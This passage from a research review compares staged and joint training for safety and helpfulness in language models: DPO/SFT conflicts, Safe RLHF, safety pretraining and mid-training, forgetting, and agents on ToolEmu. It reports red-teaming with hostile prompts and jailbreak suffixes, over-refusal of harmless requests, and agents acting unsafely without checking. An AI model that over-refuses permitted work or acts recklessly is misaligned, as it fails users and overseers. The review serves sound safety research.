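| 0 or higher (after the SFT stage) | at least 5.01 | at most 0.69 | at least 2.85 |

The staged model's DPO loss ends no better than it started, so the second stage undid all of the first. With equal weights, the model's gap is more than 0.25.

The two training examples conflict only because one number controls both answers. A model with a separate number for each prompt could fit both examples, and a staged run would then bring both losses close to zero. Real networks are somewhere in between, with billions of weights that many prompts share. Fernando and colleagues looked for conflicts in the real datasets they used by matching similar prompts across them. The matched prompts were mostly similar in sentence structure rather than meaning. Some had very different answers, which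 might indicate a conflict, but the researchers consider this inconclusive.

Early stopping could solve the problem in this example. The SFT stage passes through −5, the best compromise, on its way from below −10 to above 0, and a developer who measured both losses during this second stage could stop there. The theorem is therefore weaker evidence against staging with careful early stopping than against a long second stage that nobody checks against the first objective. Early stopping would be less reliable in a large network, where the path from one optimum to the other needn't pass near the best compromise. In the two-weight toy model, the researchers stopped each stage once its own loss fell below 0.05, and the staged run still missed the settings that suited both objectives.

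### ALRIGHT and MAXRIGHT

The most direct form of joint training computes both losses at every update and adds them. DPO and SFT use data in different formats, so this requires keeping two sets of intermediate calculations in memory. On Pythia-1B, a small open model, it increased running time by up to 53% compared with staged training. Fernando and colleagues propose two methods that use fewer computing resources by training on one objective at a time and switching often.

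Before each update, ALRIGHT randomly chooses which objective to train on, picking DPO with probability w. It then draws a batch from that objective's dataset and takes one training step on its loss. With w at 0.25, about one update in four uses preference data. Averaged over these random choices, each step points in the same direction as a step on the weighted sum f_w.

Fernando and colleagues prove that after T updates, ALRIGHT's expected gap is at most a constant multiple of log T/√T, so quadrupling the number of updates roughly halves the bound. This proof and the one against staging both assume a simplified model in which only the final layer is trained. The losses are then convex, or bowl-shaped, so training can't get stuck in a local minimum that is worse than the global one. Post-training usually changes many layers, so the guarantee for ALRIGHT usually doesn't apply in practice.

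MAXRIGHT trains on whichever objective is lagging:

1. Before the main run, train on each objective alone to estimate the lowest loss it can reach.
2. At each update, draw a batch from both datasets and measure how far each loss is above its own minimum.
3. Multiply the DPO shortfall by w and the SFT shortfall by 1 − w.
4. Take one training step on the objective with the larger result, then return to step 2.

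The preliminary runs require extra compute, although a team can reuse their results for every value of w. Measuring both losses at every update also slows training. A faster version measures both only every k updates, and in between it measures only the loss for the objective it is training on. The main experiments used a k of 10. When the researchers raised k to 1,000 on Pythia-1B, the model swung widely between the objectives and lost the intended balance, much as it does in a staged run.

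The largest experiment used Llama-3-8B, with 24,000 instructions answered by GPT-4 for SFT and 6,000 pairs of answers for DPO. All runs used LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains small added matrices. The researchers tested knowledge with MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects. For the win rate, GPT-4 Turbo compared each model's answers with those in the preference dataset's test split. Each column below pairs one way of dividing four passes over the data in staged training with the corresponding w in joint training.

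| | 3 SFT, 1 DPO (w = 0.25) | 2 SFT, 2 DPO (w = 0.5) | 1 SFT, 3 DPO (w = 0.75) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **MMLU** | | | |
| Staged | 73.18% | 72.80% | 72.68% |
| Summed losses | 73.45% | 73.40% | 72.29% |
| ALRIGHT | 74.66% | 72.65% | 75.50% |
| MAXRIGHT | 72.35% | 73.42% | 74.24% |
| **Win rate** | | | |
| Staged | 57.19% | 65.62% | 59.38% |
| Summed losses | 81.88% | 84.22% | 88.42% |
| ALRIGHT | 88.28% | 85.78% | 87.34% |
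| MAXRIGHT | 86.56% | 86.09% | 83.75% |

ALRIGHT improved the most over staging, by about 3 points on MMLU and 31 points in win rate. The MMLU results were uneven, and ALRIGHT and MAXRIGHT each scored below the staged model in one of the three columns, but every joint method beat the staged model's win rate by at least 18 points.

Forgetting alone doesn't easily explain the win rates. The theorem covers DPO followed by SFT, but these Llama runs did SFT first and DPO last, so the staged models should have been strongest on preference data, where they did worst. GPT-4 Turbo may have favoured the style of the GPT-4 answers in the SFT data, and the staged models could have partly lost that style during DPO. Some of joint training's advantage may also come from its stopping rule, which let it end once it matched reference results from an earlier ALRIGHT run. Staged training had no stopping rule.

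The Pythia-1B runs fit the theory better. With DPO first, the staged models favoured the SFT objective, even after five passes of DPO and only one of SFT. With SFT first, they did better on the DPO loss and generally worse on the SFT loss.

### Does the argument apply to safety and helpfulness?

The two objectives Fernando and colleagues study are the DPO loss and the SFT loss, not safety and helpfulness. The preference pairs come from Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, but the researchers didn't measure how often the models refused or gave harmful responses. The experiments therefore can't show whether joint training makes a model safer at a given level of helpfulness.

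The argument applies to any two objectives that share weights. The one-number proof would also work with SFT in both stages, such as refusals first and helpful answers second, as long as raising the number made the helpful answers more likely and the refusals less likely. A long helpfulness stage would then overshoot the best compromise, just as the SFT stage does in the original proof.

How much this matters depends on how strongly the objectives conflict. Helpfulness and safety conflict mainly on dangerous prompts and on harmless ones that resemble them. Most requests for recipes or code raise no safety question. The conflict may therefore affect fewer prompts than in the Llama runs, where the two datasets could conflict on almost any prompt because one rewarded GPT-4's answers and the other rewarded the preferences of human raters. But a small loss of safety can matter more, since a model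 that starts answering a few dangerous requests may not be usable, while one that becomes slightly less polished still is.

### Safe RLHF and its adjustable penalty

A year before Fernando and colleagues' work, Safe RLHF had already trained on safety and helpfulness jointly. Dai and colleagues fitted a reward model for helpfulness and a cost model for harm, then used both throughout reinforcement learning. They wanted the highest average reward for which the average cost, plus a safety margin, stayed at or below zero. Writing J_R for the average reward and J_C for the average cost plus the margin, training solves

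$$\min_{\theta}\,\max_{\lambda\ge 0}\;\big[-J_R(\theta)+\lambda\,J_C(\theta)\big]$$

The algorithm alternates between updating the assistant's weights θ and the multiplier λ. While the answers are too harmful, J_C is positive and λ rises, so harm counts for more in the next updates. Once the model meets the limit, λ falls and helpfulness counts for more again. MAXRIGHT is similar, but it compares each loss with its own best value, while Safe RLHF compares harm with a fixed limit.

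For that comparison to work, Dai and colleagues trained the cost model on harmfulness rankings and on a safe or unsafe label for each answer, so that harmful answers would score above zero and harmless ones below.

They ran the procedure three times, starting from Alpaca-7B. In each round, they sampled answers from the current model, had crowdworkers label and rank them, trained new reward and cost models, and then ran reinforcement learning. Before the second and third rounds, researchers also attacked the model with hostile prompts and added the successful attacks to the data. By the third round, the model was safe enough that training mostly preserved its harmlessness.

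Human raters judged 53.08% of Alpaca-7B's answers to the team's evaluation prompts harmful, compared with 2.45% of the final model's. In the raters' head-to-head comparisons, the final model scored 364 Elo points higher than Alpaca-7B for helpfulness and 238 points higher for harmlessness. On the usual Elo scale, that means winning about 89% and 80% of comparisons. When GPT-4 was the judge, the gains were 245 and 268 points.

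Dai and colleagues also tested seven fixed weights on harm, from 0.01 to 100. The lowest and highest weights improved either helpfulness or harmlessness but worsened the other. Weights of 1 and 2 balanced the two better, but still did worse than the adjustable multiplier. In another comparison, crowdworkers gave a single overall preference instead of separate judgements on helpfulness and harm. They agreed with each other 61.65% of the time, compared with 69.00% for helpfulness and 66.53% for safety. Reinforcement learning on these overall preferences made the model more helpful, but improved harmlessness much less than Safe RLHF did.

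These results support keeping two separate signals and adjusting the balance during training. They don't show that joint training beats staging, because none of the comparisons included a separate safety stage. Wachi and colleagues, who developed the staged method SACPO, also criticise Safe RLHF for often producing harmless but unhelpful answers.

### How both theorems can be true

Wachi and colleagues proved that training in two stages can reach the joint optimum, while Fernando and colleagues proved that it can fall short however long training continues. Both results can hold because they concern different kinds of second stage. In SACPO, the method Wachi and colleagues studied, the second stage penalises drift from the first-stage model, so the first objective still influences training. Their proof also assumes that the model can represent any set of probabilities and that each stage reaches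 its exact optimum. Fernando and colleagues study a model with a limited number of weights, and their second stage is plain SFT with no reference model. The SFT loss is lowest when the model reproduces the SFT data, regardless of how the model behaved before.

A small example shows how these assumptions differ. Suppose a model has one adjustable number, which sets the same chance of refusal for a harmless prompt and a dangerous one. That chance starts at one half. Complying with the harmless prompt scores 2 points, refusing the dangerous one scores 1 point, and the KL coefficient is 1. Joint training maximises the sum of the two expected scores minus the KL drift on both prompts. The staged runs train for helpfulness first and then for safety, and each stage reaches its exact optimum.

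| Training | Refusal rate after helpfulness stage | Final refusal rate |
|---|---|---|
| Joint | – | 38% |
| Staged, penalising drift on both prompts | 27% | 38% |
| Staged, penalising drift only on the current stage's prompt | 12% | 27% |
| As above, but with no penalty in the safety stage | 12% | 100% |

In the second row, staging matches joint training exactly even though the model is far too simple to satisfy SACPO's assumptions, so limited flexibility doesn't always break the equivalence. The third row is closer to an ordinary staged DPO run, where the penalty covers only the current stage's prompts. The helpfulness stage also makes the model comply with the dangerous prompt, and no penalty discourages this. The safety stage only partly restores the refusals, because it penalises drift from this overly compliant model. The last row has the same flaw as Fernando and colleagues' example.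 With no penalty, the safety stage keeps raising the refusal rate until the model refuses everything.

SACPO's theorem assumes exact optimisation over every possible set of probabilities, which real training never achieves. It also assumes a reference model. DPO normally has one, SFT normally doesn't, and reinforcement learning does if the developer includes a KL penalty. A team that fine-tunes a safety-trained model on new instructions with plain SFT is therefore close to the case in which Fernando and colleagues proved that staging can fail. A team that adds a DPO safety stage to a helpful model is closer to SACPO's conditions but still doesn't fully meet them.

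Fernando and colleagues argue that even a KL penalty can't prevent forgetting when the two stages use different data. The third row of the example supports this claim, but the penalty still makes a large difference, because without it the refusal rate goes to 100%. To get the result in the second row, a developer would have to measure drift on helpfulness prompts during the safety stage and on dangerous prompts during the helpfulness stage. Each stage would then need prompts from both datasets, which is already a partial form of mixing.

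Limited flexibility can still cause problems in larger models. Gopalan and colleagues show that DPO finds the closest match to the true reward among the rewards its network can express, and that the result depends on how often each pair of answers appears in the data. Staged DPO approximates the reward twice, and the second approximation builds on the error from the first, while joint DPO approximates it only once. Both methods are inexact, so joint training won't necessarily do better.

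Some theoretical work treats any decline on the first objective as an argument for joint training. In *On the Non-decoupling of Supervised Fine-tuning and Reinforcement Learning in Post-training*, Niu, Bai and colleagues (2026) prove that reinforcement learning after a perfect SFT stage can never lower the SFT loss, and raises it whenever the model's answers change, even with a KL penalty. They also prove that SFT after reinforcement learning can lower the reward. They saw both effects in Qwen3-0.6B, a small model they trained to judge whether sentences are grammatical, and conclude that developers should treat the two methods as a joint problem.

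The first proof follows almost directly from its assumption that SFT has already reached its lowest possible loss, since any later change that affects the loss must then raise it. A joint run would also have to trade some SFT performance for reward. To show that staging is worse, researchers must therefore compare the staged model with a jointly trained one, not just with its own earlier version.

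### How much forgetting to expect

Experiments on forgetting give some support to the idea that the lack of a reference model matters, because SFT tends to erase more than reinforcement learning does. *Retaining by Doing* reports that reinforcement learning caused less forgetting than SFT in both Llama and Qwen models, while performing as well or better on the new task. *RL's Razor* (2025) links forgetting to KL divergence from the original model and recommends training methods that explicitly minimise this divergence. *Mitigating Forgetting Between Supervised and Reinforcement Learning Yields Stronger Reasoners* (2025) found that SFT changed the weights much more than reinforcement learning in every layer. It proposes that SFT overwrites what the model learned earlier, which is a plausible hypothesis but not an established one. These studies mostly concern knowledge and reasoning, so they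 don't establish how quickly refusals disappear.

It is also uncertain how much a model forgets when it is trained in stages. Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, tested almost 30 combinations of model and training method on 12 public benchmarks. They counted the questions that a model answered correctly before a stage and wrongly after it, and corrected for lucky guesses. They found that widely used training pipelines caused far less forgetting than earlier research had suggested. Instruction tuning caused low to moderate forgetting, with the largest losses on questions about culture and general knowledge. They also rated the forgetting in Fernando and colleagues' experiments as low, at about 2% on MMLU.

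An average score can hide larger changes, though. If a model forgets 5% of the answers it knew and learns the same number of new ones, its score stays the same. That may be acceptable for general knowledge, but it's worse for safety, because learning to refuse one dangerous request doesn't make up for starting to answer another.

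## The case for starting safety before post-training

If later post-training can weaken refusals, developers could try teaching safety before post-training begins. Advocates of this approach want safety data in every stage, including pretraining or mid-training, because they expect what a model learns early to be harder to remove. That isn't obvious, since what a model learns early is also followed by more training that could weaken it.

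The main argument for starting safety earlier is that post-training changes a model only shallowly. *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (Sam, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that the safety effects of post-training are often confined to the first few tokens of an answer, and that fine-tuning on harmless data can undo them. Including warnings and refusals throughout pretraining might instead build them into how the model represents dangerous subjects.

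### Starting at different points in pretraining

Sam and colleagues tested this by pretraining 1.7-billion-parameter models on 600 billion tokens each, with safety interventions starting after 0%, 20% or 60% of training. They took the interventions from *Safety Pretraining* (2025), an earlier project that applied them from the first token. Harmful web passages were the raw material:

- Another model rewrote harmful passages to keep the facts but explain why acting on them would be dangerous.
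- The most harmful passages became conversations in which an assistant refuses a request, gives its reasons and sometimes offers a safe alternative.
- In some runs, a special warning tag also appeared at random points in harmful passages, with a 5% chance at each token.

The warning tag enables SafeBeam, a way of generating answers that develops ten candidates at once and repeatedly discards the half in which the tag is most likely to come next. Ordinary decoding samples each token from the ten most likely options and ignores the tag.

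Before the interventions started, each model trained only on text rated safe. Starting later therefore delayed the model's first exposure to harmful subjects as well as its first refusals. A fourth model trained only on safe text throughout pretraining.

Sam and colleagues then gave all four models the same instruction tuning, which included safety examples. Next, they trained the models for one pass over GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, to test whether harmless fine-tuning would erode safety. They measured the rate of harmful responses, which they call the attack success rate. They plotted the rates without printing the values, so the models' ranking is clearer than the size of the gaps between them.

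| Test | Safest start, ordinary decoding | Safest start, SafeBeam |
|---|---|---|
| After pretraining | 20% or 60% | 0% |
| After instruction tuning | 20% or 60% | 0% |
| After maths fine-tuning | 20% | 0% |
| Optimised jailbreak suffixes | No clear difference | 20% or 60% |

The earliest start was therefore not always best. With ordinary decoding, models did better after an initial period of training on safe text, although the model trained only on safe text was the least safe after pretraining. Sam and colleagues suggest that a model needs a general grasp of language before it can learn more than shallow safety rules. They think SafeBeam benefits from an early start because it relies on a strong association between the tag and harmful content. They didn't test either explanation.

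The maths result matters most for durability, but the researchers describe it in two different ways. In the plot's caption, they favour starting at 0% or 20%, which would mean that the 60% model lost its earlier lead during fine-tuning. Elsewhere, they say that starting anywhere from 20% to 60% gave the clearest benefits after fine-tuning.

To see how the models represented harm, the researchers trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers, to distinguish safe passages from unsafe ones using only a model's internal activations. Starting safety training earlier made the passages easier to separate, slightly without the warning tag and more clearly with it. The 0% model had the cleanest separation but wasn't the safest under ordinary decoding, so a model can evidently represent the difference between safe and harmful text without acting on it.

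Starting early did little harm to capabilities or helpfulness. Average accuracy on seven capability benchmarks was 37.2% for the 0% start, 36.7% for 20%, 35.6% for 60% and 36.1% for safe text only. On harmless requests from the Alpaca dataset, the 0% and 20% models complied slightly more often under ordinary decoding. Under SafeBeam they refused slightly more often, but a larger share of their remaining answers was helpful. Most Alpaca requests don't resemble dangerous ones, so the dataset is a weak test of over-refusal.

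The experiment doesn't separate timing from quantity. The 0% model trained on the safety-modified mixture for all 600 billion tokens, the 20% model for 480 billion and the 60% model for 240 billion. Sam and colleagues acknowledge this, but point out that more intervention data didn't consistently make models safer. That is evidence against more always being better, but a moderate amount could still be best regardless of when training includes it. A test of timing alone would give each model the same safety text and vary only when it appeared in training.

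### Safety as part of mid-training

In *Safety Mid-Training*, Zhao, Jiang and colleagues (2026) start later, in mid-training, and use far less data. They argue that safe answers depend on the same abilities as good answers in general: understanding what the user wants, applying relevant knowledge and anticipating consequences. If a model learns safety through those abilities, later training on general tasks should exercise them rather than weaken them.

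They collected about 185,000 prompts, 23% of them unsafe, and had the base model write a short document about each one. Every document has the same seven headings: task, core goal, relevant knowledge, key constraints, possible consequences, best feasible path, and verification. For a maths problem, the "best feasible path" is a way to solve it. For a request to steal someone's login details, it steers the user towards legitimate account recovery.

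The base model then wrote a reasoning trace and an answer, using the document and a reference answer as guidance. Another model, Qwen3-32B, checked the results, and the researchers kept only those that passed. The final corpus had about 200 million tokens of documents and reasoning, shuffled together.

Before any post-training, this stage cut the attack success rate of the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model from 34.1% to 6.6%. It also raised average utility, a score across seven benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning, truthfulness and instruction following, from 47.6% to 73.1%. The mid-training data included chat-formatted answers, so some of the gain in utility probably came from the model learning to answer questions at all.

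Zhao and colleagues next ran SFT on 10,000 examples, which were either half safety and half general or all general. They compared their models with base models that went straight to SFT and with models first trained on data from two earlier projects, *Safety Pretraining* and *Alignment Pretraining*. Each cell below gives the attack success rate after the half-safety SFT, then the rate after the general-only SFT.

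| Training before SFT | 1.7B | 4B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17.2% / 26.3% | 10.8% / 13.6% | 12.6% / 11.6% |
| *Safety Pretraining* data | 12.4% / 37.1% | 7.7% / 17.3% | 5.0% / 15.9% |
| *Alignment Pretraining* data | 12.3% / 28.0% | 7.3% / 14.5% | 4.6% / 18.0% |
| Safety mid-training | 8.9% / 11.2% | 5.5% / 7.6% | 3.4% / 5.1% |

Safety mid-training gave the lowest rate in every column, and removing safety examples from SFT raised it by only about two points. The mid-trained 4B model also had higher utility, scoring 74.9% after either kind of SFT, compared with 65.6% and 59.4% for the model without mid-training.

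The middle two rows don't fit the general claim that early safety lasts. After general-only SFT, those models were less safe at every size than models with no earlier safety training. The comparison is confounded because their SFT answers came from a safety-mid-trained model and their training used a smaller batch size. Still, early exposure isn't enough by itself, and Zhao and colleagues' results may depend on their data format.

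The general-only SFT was also a fairly weak test of whether safety persists. Its examples contained no dangerous prompts, but they kept the same style of reasoning, and the system prompt told the model to be "helpful and safe" and to consider the consequences of its answer. The 8B model without mid-training was slightly safer after this SFT than after the version with 5,000 safety examples. Ordinary instruction data without these cues might erode safety more.

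The researchers also followed mid-training with GRPO (group relative policy optimization), a form of reinforcement learning that compares several answers to the same prompt. They used 5,000 prompts and had Qwen3-32B score the answers. When half the prompts concerned safety, the mid-trained 4B model scored 5.9 points higher on safety and 4.0 points higher on utility than the base model given the same training. Switching to general prompts, with no reward for safety, lowered the base model's final safety score by 13.2 points but the mid-trained model's by only 1.4.

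It is unclear how much of this comes from timing, because the mid-trained models also received much more safety data. Their mid-training included about 43,000 unsafe prompts, while the models that went straight to SFT were trained on 5,000 safety prompts or none. Adding a large safety stage before post-training helped, but the same data might have helped as much during post-training.

The share of unsafe prompts in the mid-training data also mattered. Zhao and colleagues varied this share for the 4B model, keeping the total amount of data fixed and running no SFT afterwards.

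| Unsafe share | Attack success | Over-refusal | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 46.6% | 1.1% | 80.2% |
| 25% | 8.5% | 9.7% | 81.6% |
| 50% | 9.0% | 19.4% | 79.9% |
| 75% | 4.7% | 34.9% | 79.8% |
| 100% | 0.0% | 88.0% | 45.0% |

(These attack and utility averages use three benchmarks each, so they differ from the figures above.)

The shared format didn't improve safety without unsafe prompts. On the same three safety benchmarks, the unmodified base model averaged 42.3%, slightly better than the model mid-trained on general prompts alone. A model mid-trained only on unsafe prompts refused most harmless requests that sounded dangerous. Moving safety training earlier therefore still leaves the choice of whether to mix it with other training or keep it separate, and mixing worked much better in this stage.

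### Compassion values that later training weakened

Seawell, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026), in *Helpfulness Hurts*, found that a different kind of lesson was much less durable. They started with a Llama 3.1 8B model that had been mid-trained on 3,000 synthetic examples about compassion for animals. They then fine-tuned copies on 5,000 examples of either coding data or general helpfulness data from the Dolly dataset.

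The main benchmark, ANIMA, consists of questions in which animals' interests are at stake, and another language model scores the answers. One question comes from a farmer who wants to cull wild horses. An answer that covered only the logistics scored 0%, while one that presented culling as a likely solution but also discussed its ethics and humane alternatives scored 100%.

| Training after mid-training | ANIMA score, 30 English questions |
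|---|---|
| None | 60.2% |
| SFT on helpfulness data | 35.7% |
| SFT on coding data | 65.2% |
| GRPO on helpfulness prompts | 15.4% |
| GRPO on coding prompts | 30.3% |

Helpfulness training weakened the model's expression of compassion much more than coding training did. Seawell and colleagues think this is because helpfulness data overlaps with compassion more than coding data does in the model's internal representations, though they didn't measure those representations. Later training data may therefore matter as much as when a developer introduces a value.

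Some of the drop after SFT may reflect general damage to the model. Its score on the benchmark's control questions fell from 56% to 22% after training on Dolly but rose to 78% after training on code. Two of 20 sampled answers from the Dolly-trained model were also partly garbled.

GRPO did more damage than SFT, even with a KL penalty and only 1,500 prompts. This runs against earlier evidence that SFT tends to cause more forgetting than reinforcement learning. The reward models are a plausible reason, since they were trained on human preferences that seldom concern animals and may have penalised unsolicited remarks about animals. The helpfulness and coding runs also used different reward models, so the prompts alone don't explain the gap between their scores.

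These experiments measured values rather than refusals. ANIMA rewards a model for raising considerations the user may not have asked about. Training on short, direct answers could suppress that habit without making the model more willing to help with a dangerous request. The study is therefore weaker evidence about how fast refusals fade than about whether mid-trained behaviour can fade at all.

The study also doesn't show when to teach compassion, because every version received the same 3,000 compassion examples in mid-training and none received them in post-training instead. The researchers also didn't test a Llama model without the compassion stage, so it's unclear how much of the initial 60.2% came from mid-training.

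### Separating timing from quantity

In one comparison, Zhao and colleagues used the same data, their reasoning traces, to train the 4B base model through either mid-training or ordinary SFT. Mid-training gave a lower attack success rate (7.5% versus 22.8%) and higher utility (74.7% versus 68.9%). They conclude that the mid-training stage itself makes the data more effective.

But both runs began from the same base model, so the data came at the same point in each. The runs differed in their training recipe. Mid-training made one pass over the data and trained the model to predict every token, including the prompt, while standard SFT made three passes and trained it only on the answer. The traces were also in chat format, so they would count as instruction data under the definition in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026), which limits alignment mid-training to pretraining-style documents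 without user and assistant turns. The result may be better evidence about how to train on safety data than about when to do it.

The SFT run was also an oddly weak baseline. It used about 182,000 traces, yet the team's ordinary SFT on about 9,000 examples written by the same base model reached 10.8%. The average also leaves out WildJailbreak, a set of disguised harmful requests, because the training data drew on the same source. On that benchmark the ranking reversed, with an attack success rate of 3.3% for SFT and 28.7% for mid-training.

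*Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* instead keeps the training stage fixed and varies the amount of data from 1 million to 1 billion tokens on three larger models. This can isolate the effect of quantity, but comparing stages would require using the same data at different stages.

*Alignment Pretraining* comes closer to testing timing. It varied when models saw text about AI behaving well or badly: throughout pretraining, only during mid-training (the last 9% of base-model training), or only in the final 1%. The two late versions used the same 500-million-token mix. When measured before post-training, later insertion changed the models' behaviour most. After post-training, the model that had seen positive examples throughout pretraining did best, with a misalignment rate of 13.2%, compared with 15.2% for the model that saw them only in the final 1%.

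We would expect this reversal if early lessons last longer, but the gap is only two points, and the researchers describe the trend after post-training as less clear. In *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026), the source of the compassion data, Brazilek and Tidmarsh cite this result and suggest that mixing their documents throughout pretraining might have worked better. They also note that late placement could strengthen the effect because the model learns the material last.

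## Does it matter whether safety comes first or last?

The best way to test whether order matters is to train the same model on the same two stages in both orders. Few researchers have done this. In the only matched pair of runs in the SACPO experiments, training safety first did slightly better, but the difference was too small to rule out chance. Bhandari and colleagues ran a larger test with DPO, training Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on two objectives in both orders for each of four datasets.

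### Both orders on the same preference data

Two of the datasets cover both harmlessness and helpfulness. HH-RLHF, Anthropic's preference data, uses different prompts for each quality. In PKU-SafeRLHF, many harmlessness pairs contrast a refusal with a plainly unsafe answer. The other two datasets have no safety objective. HelpSteer2 supplied the verbosity and coherence objectives, and UltraFeedback, a collection of rated model answers, supplied instruction following and honesty. Each stage trained only LoRA adapters, with β at 0.3, in one pass over up to 9,000 pairs.

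After each stage, the researchers scored the model on held-out pairs, 1,000 per objective for the two safety datasets. The model wrote no answers. They measured how far training had moved its probabilities towards the better answer in each pair:

$$\text{margin}=\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}-\log\frac{\pi_{\text{base}}(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{base}}(y_l\mid x)}\right]$$

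π_base is always the original Llama model, even though the reference model for training changes between stages. An average margin of 0.925 means training multiplied the odds of the better answer by about 22 in a typical pair, since e^(0.925/0.3) is about 22. Accuracy is the share of pairs with a margin above zero. The original model has a margin of 0 and an accuracy of 50% by definition. An accuracy of 60% means training raised the odds of the better answer in 60% of the pairs, not that the model ranks 60% of them correctly.

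| Dataset and order | Harmlessness, stage 1 | Harmlessness, stage 2 | Helpfulness, stage 1 | Helpfulness, stage 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF, safety-first | 0.925 (67.0%) | 0.707 (61.4%) | −0.508 (38.1%) | 0.283 (57.8%) |
| HH-RLHF, safety-last | −0.362 (41.1%) | 0.609 (59.7%) | 0.731 (66.1%) | 0.228 (55.4%) |
| PKU-SafeRLHF, safety-first | 14.071 (95.6%) | 16.930 (95.9%) | 0.761 (51.4%) | 1.575 (58.7%) |
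| PKU-SafeRLHF, safety-last | 1.318 (73.5%) | 13.184 (95.4%) | 0.622 (67.3%) | 1.230 (57.4%) |

On HH-RLHF, the harmlessness margin fell by 23.6% during later helpfulness training, while the helpfulness margin fell by 68.8% during later harmlessness training. On PKU-SafeRLHF, harmlessness accuracy stayed at about 96% during later helpfulness training, but helpfulness accuracy fell from 67.3% to 57.4% during later harmlessness training. The average helpfulness margin doubled in the latter run, but accuracy is the better guide there because a few pairs with very large margins can raise the average while most pairs get worse.

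The finished models barely differ, although those percentages seem to favour putting safety first because safety is retained better. Safety-first leads on all four final accuracies, by 0.5 to 2.4 points. With 1,000 pairs, an accuracy near 60% has a standard error of about 1.5 points, and the team used a single random seed. Helpfulness ended up weak on both datasets whichever stage came last.

The margins suggest why. They are logarithmic, so they should add if each stage multiplies the odds by the same factor regardless of what came before, as SACPO's theorem predicts for exact optimisation. The table below adds the effect of training on an objective to the effect of training only on the other objective's data, then compares the sum with the margins after both stages.

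| Objective | Own training | Other training | Sum | Actual, trained first | Actual, trained last |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF harmlessness | 0.925 | −0.362 | 0.563 | 0.707 | 0.609 |
| HH-RLHF helpfulness | 0.731 | −0.508 | 0.223 | 0.228 | 0.283 |
| PKU harmlessness | 14.071 | 1.318 | 15.389 | 16.930 | 13.184 |
| PKU helpfulness | 0.622 | 0.761 | 1.383 | 1.230 | 1.575 |
| HelpSteer2 verbosity | 4.048 | −0.363 | 3.685 | 3.776 | 3.780 |
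| HelpSteer2 coherence | 0.925 | −0.005 | 0.920 | 0.720 | 1.023 |
| UltraFeedback instruction following | 8.195 | 6.152 | 14.347 | 15.114 | 15.745 |
| UltraFeedback honesty | 5.331 | 7.471 | 12.802 | 13.114 | 13.572 |

Every actual margin is within 27% of the sum. Harmlessness training on HH-RLHF lowered the helpfulness margin by 0.508 in the original model and by 0.503 in a model that had just trained on helpfulness. Most of the apparent forgetting is therefore damage that the harmlessness data would have caused at any point in the schedule.

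This doesn't confirm the theorem, because one short pass with LoRA changes a model only a little, and small changes to a network tend to add together whatever the training method. Longer runs can behave differently. In the four-stage test by Lou and colleagues, plain staged DPO almost wiped out the early objectives.

### What kind of forgetting this is

Bhandari and colleagues also tracked individual pairs, using the average log-probability per token and no reference model. They split the pairs into quarters by how strongly the model favoured the better answer after stage 1. When harmlessness training came second on HH-RLHF, helpfulness fell by 0.093 in the most confident quarter and not at all in the least confident one, so forgetting affected more than a few borderline preferences.

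Some of that pattern could be regression to the mean, since pairs with extreme scores tend to move back toward the average. But on PKU-SafeRLHF, the most confident harmlessness pairs gained the most from later helpfulness training (0.151, against 0.032 for the least confident), so regression to the mean alone doesn't explain the results.

To look for a cause, the researchers compared the current gradient with the gradient of the earlier objective on a fixed batch, at intervals during stage 2. A gradient gives the direction in which changing the weights would alter a loss fastest. The cosine of the two gradients averaged between −0.007 and 0.028 in all eight runs, so they were almost at right angles. If helpfulness training had directly reversed safety training, the gradients would have pointed in opposite directions, with a cosine near −1. The adapters also moved at right angles to their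 stage 1 direction, by 4.5% to 16.1% of their earlier size.

These measurements are evidence against the gradients steadily and directly opposing each other in the adapter weights, but they don't rule out most other explanations, including drift and the absence of earlier data. The cosines were just as close to zero on UltraFeedback, where the second stage greatly improved the first objective, so this measure can't distinguish a stage that helps from one that harms. The adapters also have about 84 million weights, and with that many, two gradients can share an important component and still have a tiny cosine.

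A step at right angles to a gradient can still do damage. Lin, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *OrthAlign*, write the change in a safety score g after a small change Δθ to the weights as

$$\Delta g\approx\langle\nabla g,\Delta\theta\rangle+\tfrac12\,\Delta\theta^{\top}H\,\Delta\theta$$

The first term is zero when the step is at right angles to the gradient. The second term depends on H, the curvature of the score, and needn't be zero. The second term matters most after a successful safety stage, when the model is near a peak for safety, because the gradient there is small and almost any step lowers the score.

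Neither order is consistently better. Lin and colleagues also trained in both orders, and their plain DPO runs averaged 68.7 with safety last and 64.4 with safety first, contrary to the small safety-first lead. Their method, which confines the second stage to directions that matter little for the first, averaged 77.3 with safety last and 79.6 with safety first. MORA, the method in *Explaining and Breaking the Safety-Helpfulness Ceiling via Preference Dimensional Expansion* (2026), also did better with safety first, at 86.3% against 82.1%.

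### Agents that should check before they act

These experiments all concern chat answers. *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (Plaut, 2026) studied agents, which use tools to carry out tasks over several steps. It tested them on ToolEmu, a set of 144 tasks with simulated tools. In one task, a user asks the agent to increase a patient's dose of Metformin, a diabetes drug, but doesn't give the new dose. Refusing would be safe but useless. A good agent looks up the records and asks what the dose should be.

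An evaluator model gave each attempt two scores from 0 to 3, one for safety and one for helpfulness. Plaut removed references to safety from ToolEmu's standard helpfulness instructions so that the two scores would measure different things.

To build the training data, 27 models attempted every task. Two attempts at the same task became a preference pair if their scores differed by at least two points. Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, Mistral NeMo 12B and Phi 4 were then trained by DPO with LoRA in five different sequences: safety only, helpfulness only, safety then helpfulness, helpfulness then safety, and one stage on the average of both scores. Each run used half of the tasks for training and the other half for testing. Models trained on scores from one of the two evaluators were tested with the other.

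The original models scored poorly on safety, usually because they acted at the first opportunity, so the experiment had to make them safe first. Plaut had expected them to behave safely until helpfulness training made them worse.

Write S for a model trained only on safety, H for one trained only on helpfulness, and S→H for one trained on safety and then helpfulness. The persistence of safety is

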